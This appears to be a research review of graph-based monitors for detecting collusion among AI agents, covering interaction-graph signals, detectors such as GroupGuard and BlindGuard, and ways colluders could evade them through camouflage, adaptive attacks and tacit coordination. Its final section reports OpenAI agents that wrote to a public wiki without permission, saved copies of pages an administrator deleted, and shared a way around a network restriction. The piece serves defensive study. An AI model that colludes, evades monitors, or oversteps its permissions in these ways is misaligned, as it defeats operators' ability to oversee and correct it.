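# How robust are graph-based monitors for detecting collusion among deployed AI agents

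## Collusion, interaction graphs and what robustness means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly plans a step, acts through its tools and observes the result. Companies now run many agents side by side, and these agents message one another, divide up work and in some settings pay each other. A graph-based monitor records those contacts and searches the record for patterns that suggest some of the agents are secretly working together. Regulators and exchanges already screen human markets for cartels and sham trades in a similar way. Most of the evidence on how such monitors fail comes from human fraud, because researchers have only recently begun to study collusion among AI agents. A monitor's robustness is its ability to keep working after the colluders learn about it and change their behaviour.

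### What counts as collusion

Collusion is cooperation among agents, hidden from those they answer to, that either benefits the group at others' expense or works against the task their operators set them. The usual sense of the word covers only the first case. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how interacting AI systems go wrong, starts from secretive cooperation at another party's expense, as in a price cartel, and then adds unwanted cooperation among agents whose interests already coincide. For example, two coding agents, one writing and one reviewing, that approve each other's flawed work defeat the purpose of the review even though they cheat no competitor.

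Where the task has a score, an auditor can measure the harm. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, gave teams of language-model agents joint tasks in which every combination of choices has a known value $F$. A coalition counts as collusive if its choices $\tilde{x}$ pull that value at least $\Delta$ below what the team reaches in normal operation, $x^*$:

$$F(x^*) - F(\tilde{x}) \ge \Delta$$

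Few deployed systems come with such a score, and the formula omits secrecy and intent. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) lists three common components of collusion: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a mutual benefit at someone else's expense. A record of contacts may contain traces of the agreement and the benefit, but not of the intention.

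Agents can reach the same joint behaviour with or without communicating. In explicit collusion they exchange messages about the plan, either openly or by steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. In tacit coordination they exchange no messages and adapt to what they see the others do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, cites German petrol stations, where margins in local markets of two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms that had no communication channel between them. Language-model agents can also coordinate tacitly, though the effect seems to weaken quickly as the number of agents grows. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three patient agents raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%.

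Agents can behave similarly without communicating or adapting to each other. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and 301 people to name any city, colour, month and so on. When nothing depended on the answer, two independent copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time, and two people agreed 14% of the time. Rewarding matches raised these rates to 72% and 31%, so most of the agreement between copies was there before they had any reason to coordinate. When differing answers were rewarded instead, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

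Running agents from different companies reduces the problem without removing it. Different models in the same experiment still agreed 36% of the time with no incentive. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These models are older, but newer ones may be no more diverse, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

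Similar behaviour by two agents is weak evidence of collusion, because copies of the same model can act alike without any contact. A monitor needs a baseline for how often this happens. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls telling coordination from correlation the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI agents. Competition authorities know this as the problem of parallel behaviour without agreement.

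Agents can also coordinate because they are similar. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) gave copies of one model a quiz, split the answers among their private notes and forbade sharing. The copies could all write to a wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so one copy could find another's page only by guessing its exact title. Copies of one model tend to guess the same titles. Averaged over five models, the share of answers missing from a copy's own notes that it got right by reading another copy's page rose from 17% with two copies to 56% with 128. Groups that mixed two models got fewer answers this way than the two models' separate results would predict, because each model favoured its own titles. The copies never messaged each other, so a monitor that tracked only direct messages would have recorded no contact.

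### A small interaction graph

An interaction graph represents agents or accounts as nodes and their messages, payments, trades or endorsements as edges. If every edge has a timestamp, the graph is temporal, and a monitor can analyse the order and timing of interactions as well as who interacted with whom. Designers choose what else to include. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also treats the agents' tools as nodes, and keeps one graph of the contacts that a system's design permits and another of the contacts that occur. Similarly, a shared wiki page can be a node.

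Take eight agents, A to H, that trade data in a small marketplace. In one day A and B message each other, A writes to C, C to D, D to E, and A to F. Meanwhile F, G and H each write to both of the others. A pays B 3 units, C pays D 5 and A pays F 4, at scattered hours. F pays G 10, G pays H 10 and H pays F 10, all within five seconds. From this a monitor can compute:

| Signal | F, G and H | A to E |
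|---|---|---|
| Degree: message links an agent sends plus those it receives | F 5, G 4, H 4 | A 4, B 2, C 2, D 2, E 1 |
| Density: links inside the group, out of those possible | 6 of 6 = 1.0 | 5 of 20 = 0.25 |
| Reciprocity: share of those links that the other side returns | 6 of 6 = 1.0 | 2 of 5 = 0.4 |
| Cycle: money that returns to where it started | 10 units, F to G to H to F | none |
| Synchrony: how close in time the payments fall | within 5 seconds | hours apart |

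Degree does not single out the trio, because A, an honest broker, has as many links as G and H. Density and reciprocity do, but they would equally single out an honest writer, tester and reviewer who share a project. The cycle is harder to explain as honest behaviour. Its members traded thirty units and each ended where it began, except that F now looks like a busy seller, and A is buying from it.

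Whether a value is suspicious depends on what is normal in the population, and agent populations differ from human ones. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, mapped the replies among about 6,000 agents during the first three and a half days of Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents. The graph had a density of 0.002 and a reciprocity of 0.197, compared with a reciprocity of 0.3 to 0.7 on some human networks. The median post that drew any comment drew its first within 24 seconds, and 34% of messages were exact duplicates. On such a site, a tight group of agents that reply to each other would stand out more than it would among people, but quick replies and identical wording would be weak evidence of collusion. The figures are not a clean baseline for honest behavior, because some of the duplicates promoted cryptocurrencies and Holtz could not tell coordinated spam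 from models stuck in a loop.

Payments show the same shift. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 136.7 million payments made through x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for data and computing on demand. Investigators of sham trading among people look for machine-like timing, identical amounts and many accounts with one funder. Honest agents produce all three, because they are machines, they pay a fixed price per request, and a wallet company may fund thousands of them from a single treasury. The test that still works is whether money ever reaches anyone outside the group. By that test, 21.2% of the payments were fictitious, either self-payments or transfers inside a closed loop. Another 63.8% stayed inside clusters of linked accounts, which may be sham activity or a wallet company's own bookkeeping. In the eight-agent market, the cycle should therefore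 count as much stronger evidence of collusion than the five-second timing.

### How a graph neural network scores an agent

With eight agents a person can find the trio by eye. With thousands, a monitor has to learn what suspicious neighbourhoods look like, and a common tool is a graph neural network (GNN), a learned model that scores a node by combining its own features with those of its neighbours. It works in steps:

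1. Each agent starts with a list of numbers that describe it, such as messages sent, average payment and age of the account.
2. For each agent, the network averages the lists of its neighbours.
3. It combines that average with the agent's own list to make a new list.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3. After two rounds, an agent's list also reflects its neighbours' neighbours.
5. A final function turns the list into a score, for instance between 0 and 1.

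One round for an agent $v$ looks like this, where $h_v$ is its list, $N(v)$ its neighbours and $\sigma$ a simple non-linear function:

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \sigma\left(W_1 h_v + W_2 \cdot \text{mean}_{u \in N(v)}\, h_u\right)$$

Training consists of showing the network agents whose status is known and adjusting the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ until the scores fit.

A simplified version shows how neighbours can separate two agents whose own features are identical. Its only feature is the share of an agent's outgoing links that are returned. It runs for one round, weights the agent and its neighbours equally, and omits $\sigma$. B and G both start at 1, because everyone they write to writes back. B's only neighbour is A, whose value is one third, so B ends at 0.67. G's neighbours, F and H, are both at 1, so G stays at 1.

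If G also writes to C and D, who do not answer, its own value and its neighbours' average both fall to 0.5. Its score is then also 0.5, the same as that of A, the honest broker. This is camouflage, meaning extra, ordinary-looking activity that a colluding group adds to resemble honest participants. G has sent only two extra messages, and the ring continues as before. A real network with many features should be harder to fool than this toy example, but it would take experiments to find out how much harder.

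### Why watch contacts at all

What agents write can be poor evidence of collusion, so a monitor that ignores it may lose less than it seems to. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of three to eight agents, some of which had secret instructions to push the group toward a particular option. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. The best detector they could build from public positions caught only 5% of attempts at a false alarm rate of 1%. A monitor would have even less to read if agents encrypted their messages or used another company's channel. Text can also suggest collusion that agents don't carry out. Nakamura and colleagues observed "collusion on paper", in which agents planned in writing to collude and then often chose harmless actions.

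The case for monitoring the interaction graph rests on the premise that coordination usually requires contact or shared gains, because a group must somehow settle on a plan and its members must benefit from it. Agents can disguise what a message means more easily than they can hide from a channel's operator that they sent it.

Collusion may leave no trace in the interaction graph, although graph-based monitors assume it does. The copies in the wiki experiment had no direct contact, and tacit price-setters can coordinate using only public prices. The gains from collusion may never appear as an edge either, for example when two agents both benefit from the same test passing. Review rings, wash traders, fraud gangs and bidding cartels test the assumption in settings where real money is at stake.

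### What an opponent knows and can change

The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Keeping a detector secret gives it only limited protection, because an attacker who cannot inspect it can train a surrogate model to imitate it, find inputs that fool the surrogate, and try them on the original. Colluding agents might also learn a monitor's rules by noticing who gets suspended.

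The timing of the attack also matters. In an evasion attack, the opponent changes its own behaviour or the graph after the detector has been trained, so that the detector gives the wrong answer. G's messages to C and D are an example. In a poisoning attack, the opponent changes the training data so that the detector learns the wrong rule. For example, if F, G and H had passed money in circles for months, and the operator had then trained a detector on that record, assuming everyone in it was honest, the detector would have learned that such circles are normal.

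Researchers usually cap the attacker's power with a perturbation budget, the number of edges, nodes or features they assume it can change. G changed two edges. A certificate is a proof that no attack within the budget can change the detector's verdict. Counting edges is a crude measure because some changes are harder to make than others. G can write to anyone, but it cannot make C reply or delete A's payment from the marketplace's ledger. An experiment that lets the attacker rewire any edge therefore overstates the attacker's power. One that fixes the number of accounts may understate it, since operators can copy or restart an AI agent at almost no cost, as Idowu and colleagues point out.

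A defence has to survive an adaptive adversary, an opponent who knows at least roughly how the detector works and plans around it. NIST describes a history of defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones, and it recommends testing every new defence against adaptive attacks. Detectors for small agent teams, such as GroupGuard, need the same testing.

### Rare colluders and false alarms

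Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 agents, 20 of which collude, and its monitor detects 90% of colluders and wrongly flags 1% of honest agents (its false alarm rate). It will flag 18 colluders and about 100 of the 9,980 honest agents, so only about one in seven flags will be right. The monitor's accuracy is still 99%, but a monitor that never flagged anyone would have an accuracy of 99.8%. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.2%.

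Scoring groups of agents produces even more false alarms. Ten thousand agents form about 167 billion possible trios, so a false-alarm rate of one per million trios would still produce about 167,000 flags.

Many papers report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random guilty case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on how rare colluders are, which makes detectors easier to compare, but a high AUROC can hide errors at the top of the ranking. If the busiest 5% of honest agents score above every colluder and the other 95% score below every colluder, the AUROC is 0.95, but a monitor whose threshold allows false alarms on 1% of honest agents catches no colluders.

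Mohsin and Rahman describe an experiment in which Das and colleagues warned colluding agents about a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. At a fixed threshold, the probe then caught fewer of them, although its AUROC barely changed. A detection rate at a stated false alarm rate is less misleading than AUROC.

That figure also depends on which innocent agents the test includes. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction to collude but refused. Their re-implementation of one published detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers, so it was mostly detecting the instruction. For a graph-based monitor, the corresponding hard case is the honest writer, tester and reviewer, who are as tightly connected as F, G and H. A false alarm rate measured on agents that mostly work alone would be a poor guide to how often the monitor flags such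 a team.

### Two senses of robustness

In one sense, a monitor is robust if it keeps its detection rate, at a tolerable false alarm rate, against an adversary that adapts to it. The tolerable rate depends on what happens after an agent is flagged. If a monitor flags 18 colluders and 100 honest agents, a human reviewer can look through all 118 cases, but automatic suspension would shut out the 100 honest agents along with the colluders.

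A monitor can also be robust by limiting the gain that an undetected group can make. If it raises an alarm whenever a group's score reaches a threshold $\tau$, the quantity of interest is

$$\max_{s \,:\, \text{score}(s) < \tau} \text{gain}(s)$$

the most that a group can earn with any strategy $s$ that stays below the threshold. A monitor that keeps this number small does useful work even if it never catches anyone. There is some evidence that evasion can carry such a cost. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites work by Wang and Wellman on spoofing, a form of market manipulation that misleads other traders. Their spoofer learned to evade a series of progressively better detectors, but its manipulation became less effective as it did so, much as a spammer who misspells every word gets past the filter with a weaker advertisement. The survey adds that more sophisticated strategies might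 escape the trade-off.

In the eight-agent market, a monitor that checks whether money leaves the group would force F, G and H to pay real outsiders for their apparent turnover, which might make the scheme no longer worthwhile. Limiting gains this way suits harms that add up over many transactions, such as overcharging, but helps little when one success is enough, as when two agents let a single piece of sabotaged code through review.

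## Detectors built for small teams of language-model agents

Most detectors for AI agents come from experiments in which a few language-model agents answer a question together. Each agent posts an answer, reads what the others wrote and revises its answer over a few rounds. The team then settles on a final answer, often by majority vote. Some agents are hostile and try to steer the team to a wrong answer. These teams are much smaller than the marketplaces and social sites where a graph-based monitor would be most useful, but the experimenters know which agents are hostile, so they can count a detector's mistakes.

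### How GroupGuard scores a group

*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector built specifically for colluding groups. The colluders know who their partners are and follow the public conversation, but they can act only by sending messages and cannot change code or past messages. They use one of three strategies. In false consensus, they endorse each other so that a wrong answer looks like the settled view. In targeted suppression, they wear down one colleague's credibility. In group exclusion, they reject whatever an outsider proposes.

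An extra language model, the auditor, reads each message and labels it as support, question or information. It adds up the labels over the rounds into a weighted graph, in which the weight of an edge grows with how often one agent supports or questions another. The result is more than a contact log, and it depends on the auditor reading the text correctly. A community-detection algorithm then searches the support edges for tight clusters. For each cluster $C$ in a team $V$, GroupGuard computes a loyalty score, which is high when members support each other, and an aggression score, which is high when they question outsiders:

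$$S_{\text{loyalty}}(C) = \frac{\sum_{i,j \in C} w_{ij}^{\text{support}}}{|C|\,(|C|-1)} \qquad S_{\text{aggression}}(C) = \frac{\sum_{i \in C,\, j \notin C} w_{ij}^{\text{question}}}{|C| \cdot |V \setminus C|}$$

The score for false consensus is a weighted average of the two:

$$S_{\text{consensus}}(C) = \alpha\, S_{\text{loyalty}}(C) + (1-\alpha)\, S_{\text{aggression}}(C)$$

For example, suppose P and Q collude against R, S and T in a team of five, and each weight is the share of three rounds in which the message occurred. P supports Q in every round (1) and Q supports P in two (0.67), so their loyalty is 1.67 / 2 = 0.83. P questions R in every round (1), while Q questions R in two rounds (0.67) and S in one (0.33). These weights total 2 out of a possible 6, so their aggression is 0.33. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the value Tao and colleagues use, the consensus score is 0.58.

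Suppose instead that all five are honest, and R and S have both worked out the right answer. They back each other in every round, and each corrects T in two rounds. Their loyalty is 1, their aggression is 1.33 / 6 = 0.22 and their consensus score is 0.61, slightly higher than the colluders' score. The formula measures how closely a bloc sticks together and how hard it presses others, and an honest pair with the right answer may do both.

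The score also depends on team size, because the aggression term averages over every outsider. In a team of 20, the same messages from P and Q would give an aggression of 0.06 and a consensus score of 0.44. An operator would therefore need a different alarm threshold for each team size. For group exclusion, GroupGuard replaces aggression with the share of outsiders that the cluster has questioned at all. P and Q have questioned two of the three outsiders, which gives them an exclusion score of 0.75.

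The auditor detects targeted suppression by looking for its victim, an agent that receives unusually many questions, has few critics, and whose share of supportive messages has dropped sharply. It counts questions as unusually many when they are more than two standard deviations above the average. But none of five numbers can be more than two standard deviations above their mean, so if the average covers a single five-agent team, as the description suggests, the rule can never flag anyone. Tao and colleagues also tried cut-offs of three and four standard deviations, and accuracy hardly changed (85.4% at two, 84.3% at three, 84.7% at four). Either they averaged over something larger than one team, or another part of the system was catching these attackers.

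### Test questions and cut links

GroupGuard treats an agent with a high score only as a suspect, then gives it multiple-choice questions about everyday disputes at work. In one, a colleague points out a missing check in the agent's code. The options range from thanking the colleague and fixing the code, which earns 0.1 points, to rallying supporters who insist that the team has already discussed the matter, which earns 1 point.

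A language model drafts the questions. A search procedure then keeps the ones that best separate hostile from honest agents in a simulation where everyone's role is known. The value of a question $q$ is the gap between the two groups' expected scores:

$$f(q) = \mathbb{E}[\text{score}_{\text{hostile}}(q)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{score}_{\text{honest}}(q)]$$

If hostile agents average 0.9 on a question and honest agents 0.2, the question's value is 0.7. This step needs examples of hostile agents, so GroupGuard is "training-free", as Tao and colleagues call it, only in the sense that it doesn't train a neural network.

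The questions presumably work because a secret instruction to gang up on colleagues affects how an agent answers other questions about them. Colluders with a different aim might not reveal themselves this way. For example, two coding agents that approve each other's flawed work have no particular reason to react badly to criticism of a schedule. The experiments also did not include agents that recognised the questions as a test.

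When an agent fails the test, GroupGuard permanently deletes its outgoing links, so the agent can still read messages but no other agent receives what it writes. This also happens to honest agents that fail the test.

### What the GroupGuard results support

The main experiments used teams of five agents, two of them colluding, and allowed up to three rounds of discussion. Tao and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of five standard datasets, three on school mathematics, one on general knowledge and one on programming. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 and two sizes of Qwen3, all open-weight models. Each team's links followed a fully connected, star, layered or mesh layout.

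Colluders usually did more damage than the same number of attackers working separately. With DeepSeek-V3.1, false consensus led the team to a wrong answer on 46.4% of questions, compared with 31.6% when two attackers pushed false facts independently. But with the larger Qwen3 model, targeted suppression succeeded about as often as independent misinformation (47.8% and 47.4%).

GroupGuard's average detection accuracy ranged from 71% to 88% depending on the attack and the model, and from 81% to 92% in the tests of different layouts. These figures are hard to judge because Tao and colleagues do not define accuracy. If they scored each agent separately, a detector that called every agent honest would be right about three agents in five, or 60%. The results for AutoDefense, a text-based defence they ran for comparison, suggest that they did score agents separately. Every AutoDefense figure is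 a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, as it would be for a share of 500 verdicts (five agents on each of 100 questions). GroupGuard's own figures are all whole percentages, so Tao and colleagues may have counted those differently.

The baseline matters most for judging the graph layer. On false consensus, the graph layer alone reached 63.4% accuracy, and adding the test questions raised this to 83.2%. If the baseline is 60%, the graph layer performed poorly by itself, though it may still have been a useful first screen. GroupGuard questions only the agents the graph layer flags, and the full system caught about 89% of the false-consensus colluders, so the graph layer must have flagged at least that share. But for its accuracy to be only 63.4%, it must also have flagged more than half of the honest agents.

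The test questions cleared most of those agents, but not all. Tao and colleagues report precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of colluders caught). Their figures imply that, in teams of five with two colluders, the full system wrongly flagged between 7% and 20% of honest agents, depending on the task and the attack. Most flags were still right, but only because 40% of the agents were colluding. At these rates, nearly all flags would be wrong on a platform where only 20 in 10,000 agents collude.

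Cutting the links did restore the team's performance. Under false consensus, teams of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents returned to 94.2% correct answers, close to their level without an attack. A team of five can apparently lose an honest member occasionally and still solve school mathematics. Losing one would do more harm in tasks where each agent does a part that no other agent can do.

Tao and colleagues also ran teams of 10 and 20 agents. Their three GroupGuard results for 20 agents (83.2%, 85.4% and 88.0%) are identical to the detection averages for five-agent teams, which looks like a copying error. That leaves the 10-agent runs as the only evidence that the method scales.

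The colluders in these experiments were told to hide their coordination but knew nothing about the detector. They were also told to endorse and question in the same ways that GroupGuard counts. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that in practice "malicious agents may adopt more adaptive camouflage strategies" to evade graph-based monitoring, and leave that to future research. Their results therefore describe how GroupGuard performs against colluders that do not adapt.

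### What other detectors take from the graph

Other detectors for agent teams rely more heavily on message text. G-Safeguard, a common point of comparison, is a graph neural network that learns from labelled attacks. GUARDIAN uses a temporal graph. According to Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, it learns to compress and rebuild the record of a discussion, and flags the agents and messages that it rebuilds badly. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained their detector only on ordinary conversations, without labelled attacks. XG-Guard, which Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, adds a word-by-word analysis that shows a reviewer which words made an agent look suspicious. SentinelAgent, by He and colleagues, follows a task through a chain of agents and tools.

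| Detector | What it reads from the graph | What it reads from the text | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupGuard | Clusters of mutual support, and whom they question | Whether a message supports, questions or informs | Simulated hostile agents, for choosing test questions |
| SentinelAgent | The route of a task, compared with known attack routes | A language model's verdict on each message or tool call | A list of attack routes that experts have checked |
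| G-Safeguard | Who receives whose messages | A numerical summary of each message | Labelled attacks |
| GUARDIAN | Who receives whose messages, round by round | A numerical summary of each message | Conversations without labels |
| BlindGuard | Whose messages to average into an agent's profile | A numerical summary of each message | Ordinary conversations |
| XG-Guard | Whose messages to blend into an agent's profile | Numerical summaries of each message and each word | Ordinary conversations |

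The numerical summary is an embedding, a list of numbers that a small language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. BlindGuard describes each agent by three of them: the embedding of its own message, the average over its neighbours and the average over the whole team. A small neural network condenses the three into one list $z_i$. The agent's anomaly score is its average similarity to all $N$ agents in the team, with the sign reversed:

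$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{sim}(z_i, z_j)$$

The detector gives a high score to an agent that resembles no other agent. The training data contain no hostile agents, so Miao and colleagues create artificial ones by adding random noise to the embeddings of ordinary messages.

XG-Guard works similarly, scoring an agent by its distance from the average of the discussion. Neither score measures reciprocity, density or cycles. Both detectors look for outliers, and colluders who agree with each other stand out less as their number grows. Suppose that in a team of ten, every honest agent's position is 0 and every colluder's is 1. With two colluders, the average is 0.2, so the colluders are 0.8 away from it and the honest agents are 0.2 away. With five colluders, the average is 0.5 and every agent is equally far from it. Pan and colleagues explicitly assume that most agents in a discussion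 are honest.

One of BlindGuard's experiments suggests that the links between agents may add little. Miao and colleagues removed the trained network and compared the agents' raw message embeddings, which ignores who talks to whom. On attacks that planted false information in the agents' memory, AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.05, from 0.73–0.76 to 0.71–0.75. On attacks through the agents' prompts, the full system scored 0.07 to 0.20 higher in three layouts and slightly lower in the fourth. The network also learns from the text, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to the graph.

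GroupGuard's explicit model of alliances also added little accuracy. When Tao and colleagues compared it with G-Safeguard on nine combinations of attack and model, GroupGuard led in eight, by at most 2.4 percentage points, and trailed in the ninth. Its advantage is that it needs no labelled attacks for training. G-Safeguard does, which makes it less reliable on kinds of attack it hasn't trained on. In Miao and colleagues' tests, G-Safeguard's AUROC was about 0.94 or higher on familiar kinds of attack. When they trained it on prompt attacks and tested it on memory attacks, its AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.64, while BlindGuard scored 0.73 to 0.79.

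Miao and colleagues gave BlindGuard a different kind of help by specifying how many agents to flag. Every main test had exactly three hostile agents, and BlindGuard flagged the three agents with the highest scores. When the researchers used a fixed threshold instead, the attackers' success rate rose in three of eight settings, in one case from 9% to 16%. They also ran BlindGuard on teams without attackers, and the share of correct answers stayed within two percentage points of normal. That is reassuring about the teams' output, but it does not measure how many honest agents lost their links.

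SentinelAgent makes the most use of graph structure, but it too depends on reading the messages. He et al. tested it on an email assistant in which one agent sorts incoming mail and another writes replies. A malicious email caused the second agent to send false information in the user's name. The task followed the same route as a legitimate automatic reply, from the inbox through the two agents to the outgoing mail, so SentinelAgent had to check what the messages contained and who would receive the reply. The other test case was a general-purpose assistant that received a request containing malicious code. He et al. list collusion among the threats that SentinelAgent should detect, but in both cases the attack came from outside and no agents conspired.

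### Hostile messages that look ordinary

Miao and colleagues, unlike Tao and colleagues, tested an adaptive attack, which was meant to make hostile answers more like honest ones. BlindGuard's AUROC against it was 0.76 to 0.84, depending on the layout, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 against the original attack. In another test the attackers coordinated, and BlindGuard cut their success rate after three rounds from 31–36% to 17–19% in the chain, star and random layouts.

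Miao and colleagues describe their adaptation as simple, and the scores may have barely moved because it did not make the hostile messages much more like honest ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested hostile messages that did resemble ordinary ones, the AUROC of a text-based outlier score fell from about 0.94 to between 0.5 and 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated two complete defences, G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN, so their result does not directly contradict BlindGuard's. But BlindGuard also assumes that hostile text stands out. Miao and colleagues concede that it may miss attacks that stay close to normal messages. In their error analysis, BlindGuard missed some hostile agents because their messages fitted the discussion, and flagged some honest agents because they reasoned in an unusual style.

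Colluders may also write nothing unusual, as when one coding agent approves another's flawed work. A monitor would then need to track who approves whom and how often. GroupGuard's loyalty score measures something close to this, but an outlier score for text does not. None of these experiments tested whether the pattern persists when colluders know their approvals are being counted, so they don't show how well a detector based mainly on graph structure would perform.

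### Signals from outside the graph

Zhang and colleagues propose the model's own confidence as an additional signal. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word) and gives each candidate $v$ a probability $p(v)$. Its uncertainty about a token is the entropy of those probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

Zhang and colleagues average the entropy of a message's most uncertain tokens and treat a high average as low confidence. Entropy is 0.69 when two candidate tokens are equally likely, and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%.

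In the first round of discussion, confidence distinguished hostile agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.83, even when their messages looked ordinary, compared with 0.60 for the text-based score. The AUROC for confidence fell to 0.55 by the third round, as honest agents began to repeat what the hostile ones had said. When the system withheld low-confidence messages from the start, the third-round AUROC was still 0.75. On a test of general knowledge, using confidence in this way raised the average accuracy of a team of small Llama models under attack from 38.8% to 52.7%. An undefended team scored 65% when there was no attack.

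How a team's agents are connected affects how much time a monitor has to act. Detection fell below the researchers' threshold in the first round in fully connected teams, but not until the third round in chains. Dense communication therefore helps hostile content spread before anyone locates its source.

Colluding agents probably show low confidence because they are arguing for an answer to which the model assigns a low probability. They might not show it on a task with no single right answer, such as setting a price, and honest agents can also have low confidence. The operator also needs the token probabilities, which only some providers return.

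Probes look further inside the model, at its internal activity (its activations). *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* introduces NARCBench, a set of scenarios for testing whether probes can detect collusion. The training scenarios are committee votes among four agents. In half of the runs, two of the agents first agree in a private channel to steer the vote. The probe gives each agent a deception score, and five different rules turn the scores or the activations into a verdict on the whole group. One rule sorts the scores from highest to lowest and compares the top two with the bottom two:

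$$S_{\text{split}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{[1]} + s_{[2]}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{[3]} + s_{[4]}\right)$$

Scores of 2.0, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would give a split of 1.6. The rule assumes that the number of colluding agents is known. None of the five rules uses a record of who contacted whom.

The probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 for all four open-weight models on committees from subject areas left out of the training. The researchers then applied the probes, without retraining, to blackjack games in which one agent counted cards and passed the count to a partner through innocent-sounding table talk. The best rule for each model reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples from the committee scenarios, caught 11 of 20 colluding games. The partners had agreed on their signals in a private channel beforehand, so a contact log that covered that channel would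 have linked them too.

Results were weaker in six other families of scenarios, including sabotaged code review and stock manipulation. In those scenarios, the best rule for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 caught 38% of the colluding runs at a false alarm rate of 1%. In the blackjack games, one rule caught every colluding run at that rate, but there were only 20 honest games. A detector that raises no false alarms in 20 games could still have an actual false alarm rate as high as 14%.

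All of these colluders had been told to collude. The researchers also tried the probes on pairs of agents that had not been told to collude and had to check each other's work. A software bug kept the agents from sending each other enough of the work to verify it, yet in 229 of 480 rounds at least one of them behaved collusively by the researchers' count, accepting work it could not check. The best rule reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three of the five did no better than chance. A monitor that read the text would also have found little evidence, because the agents put any coordination into words in only 2 of the 229 cases. The researchers are unsure whether the agents colluded or merely showed poor judgement. The probes may have transferred poorly because a probe trained on instructed colluders partly detects the instruction, as the detector in Mohsin and Rahman's test did.

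Probes also require access to the internals of every model they monitor. A company that runs its own open-weight agents has that access, but a marketplace that hosts other companies' agents usually has only their messages, contacts and payments.

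## Agents that coordinated through a public wiki in 2026

Detectors for agent teams start from a record of who sends messages to whom. In May and June 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI coordinated without leaving such a record by writing on DSEwiki, a German programming wiki. Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues published about 18,000 of the agents' posts on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026). Roughly 17,000 of these were edits to DSEwiki, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). The site had received 20 edits in the preceding decade.

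### What happened

The agents were working on timed web-lookup tasks. Each task was a series of questions, usually five, with long pauses in which an agent could search the web but did not yet know the next question. The agents had permission to read web pages but not to write to them.

The agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May and first succeeded on DSEwiki on 24 May, when they began posting lists of useful links. Activity jumped on 16 June, when they started to address each other directly and pool their answers. By 19 June the site's administrator was deleting their pages, and one agent noticed and saved a backup copy where it would survive longer. On 20 June an agent posted a way around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another reported that it worked. The edits stopped abruptly after 22 June, apart from some on 1 and 2 July.

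A security alert at OpenAI on 27 June appears in the same timeline but concerned different agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the alert came from a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using an internal package server, which stored software for them to install, as a message board. Responders found the board and advised that the run did not need to stop. Between 9 and 13 July, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

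### What the logs establish

The wiki's records show what the agents wrote, when, and under which names. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reported that some signed as "OpenAIResearcher" and that server logs pointed to Microsoft cloud infrastructure that OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither fact proves who ran the agents, since anyone can type a name or rent a server. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own in a 5 September statement, which refers to the incident "where our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* printed the statement in full.

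The researchers reconstructed the rest from the posts and call their account a best guess. They don't know whether the task was part of training or testing, and they had no access to the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It is also unclear how much the sharing helped, because an edit history records who wrote to a page but not who read it.

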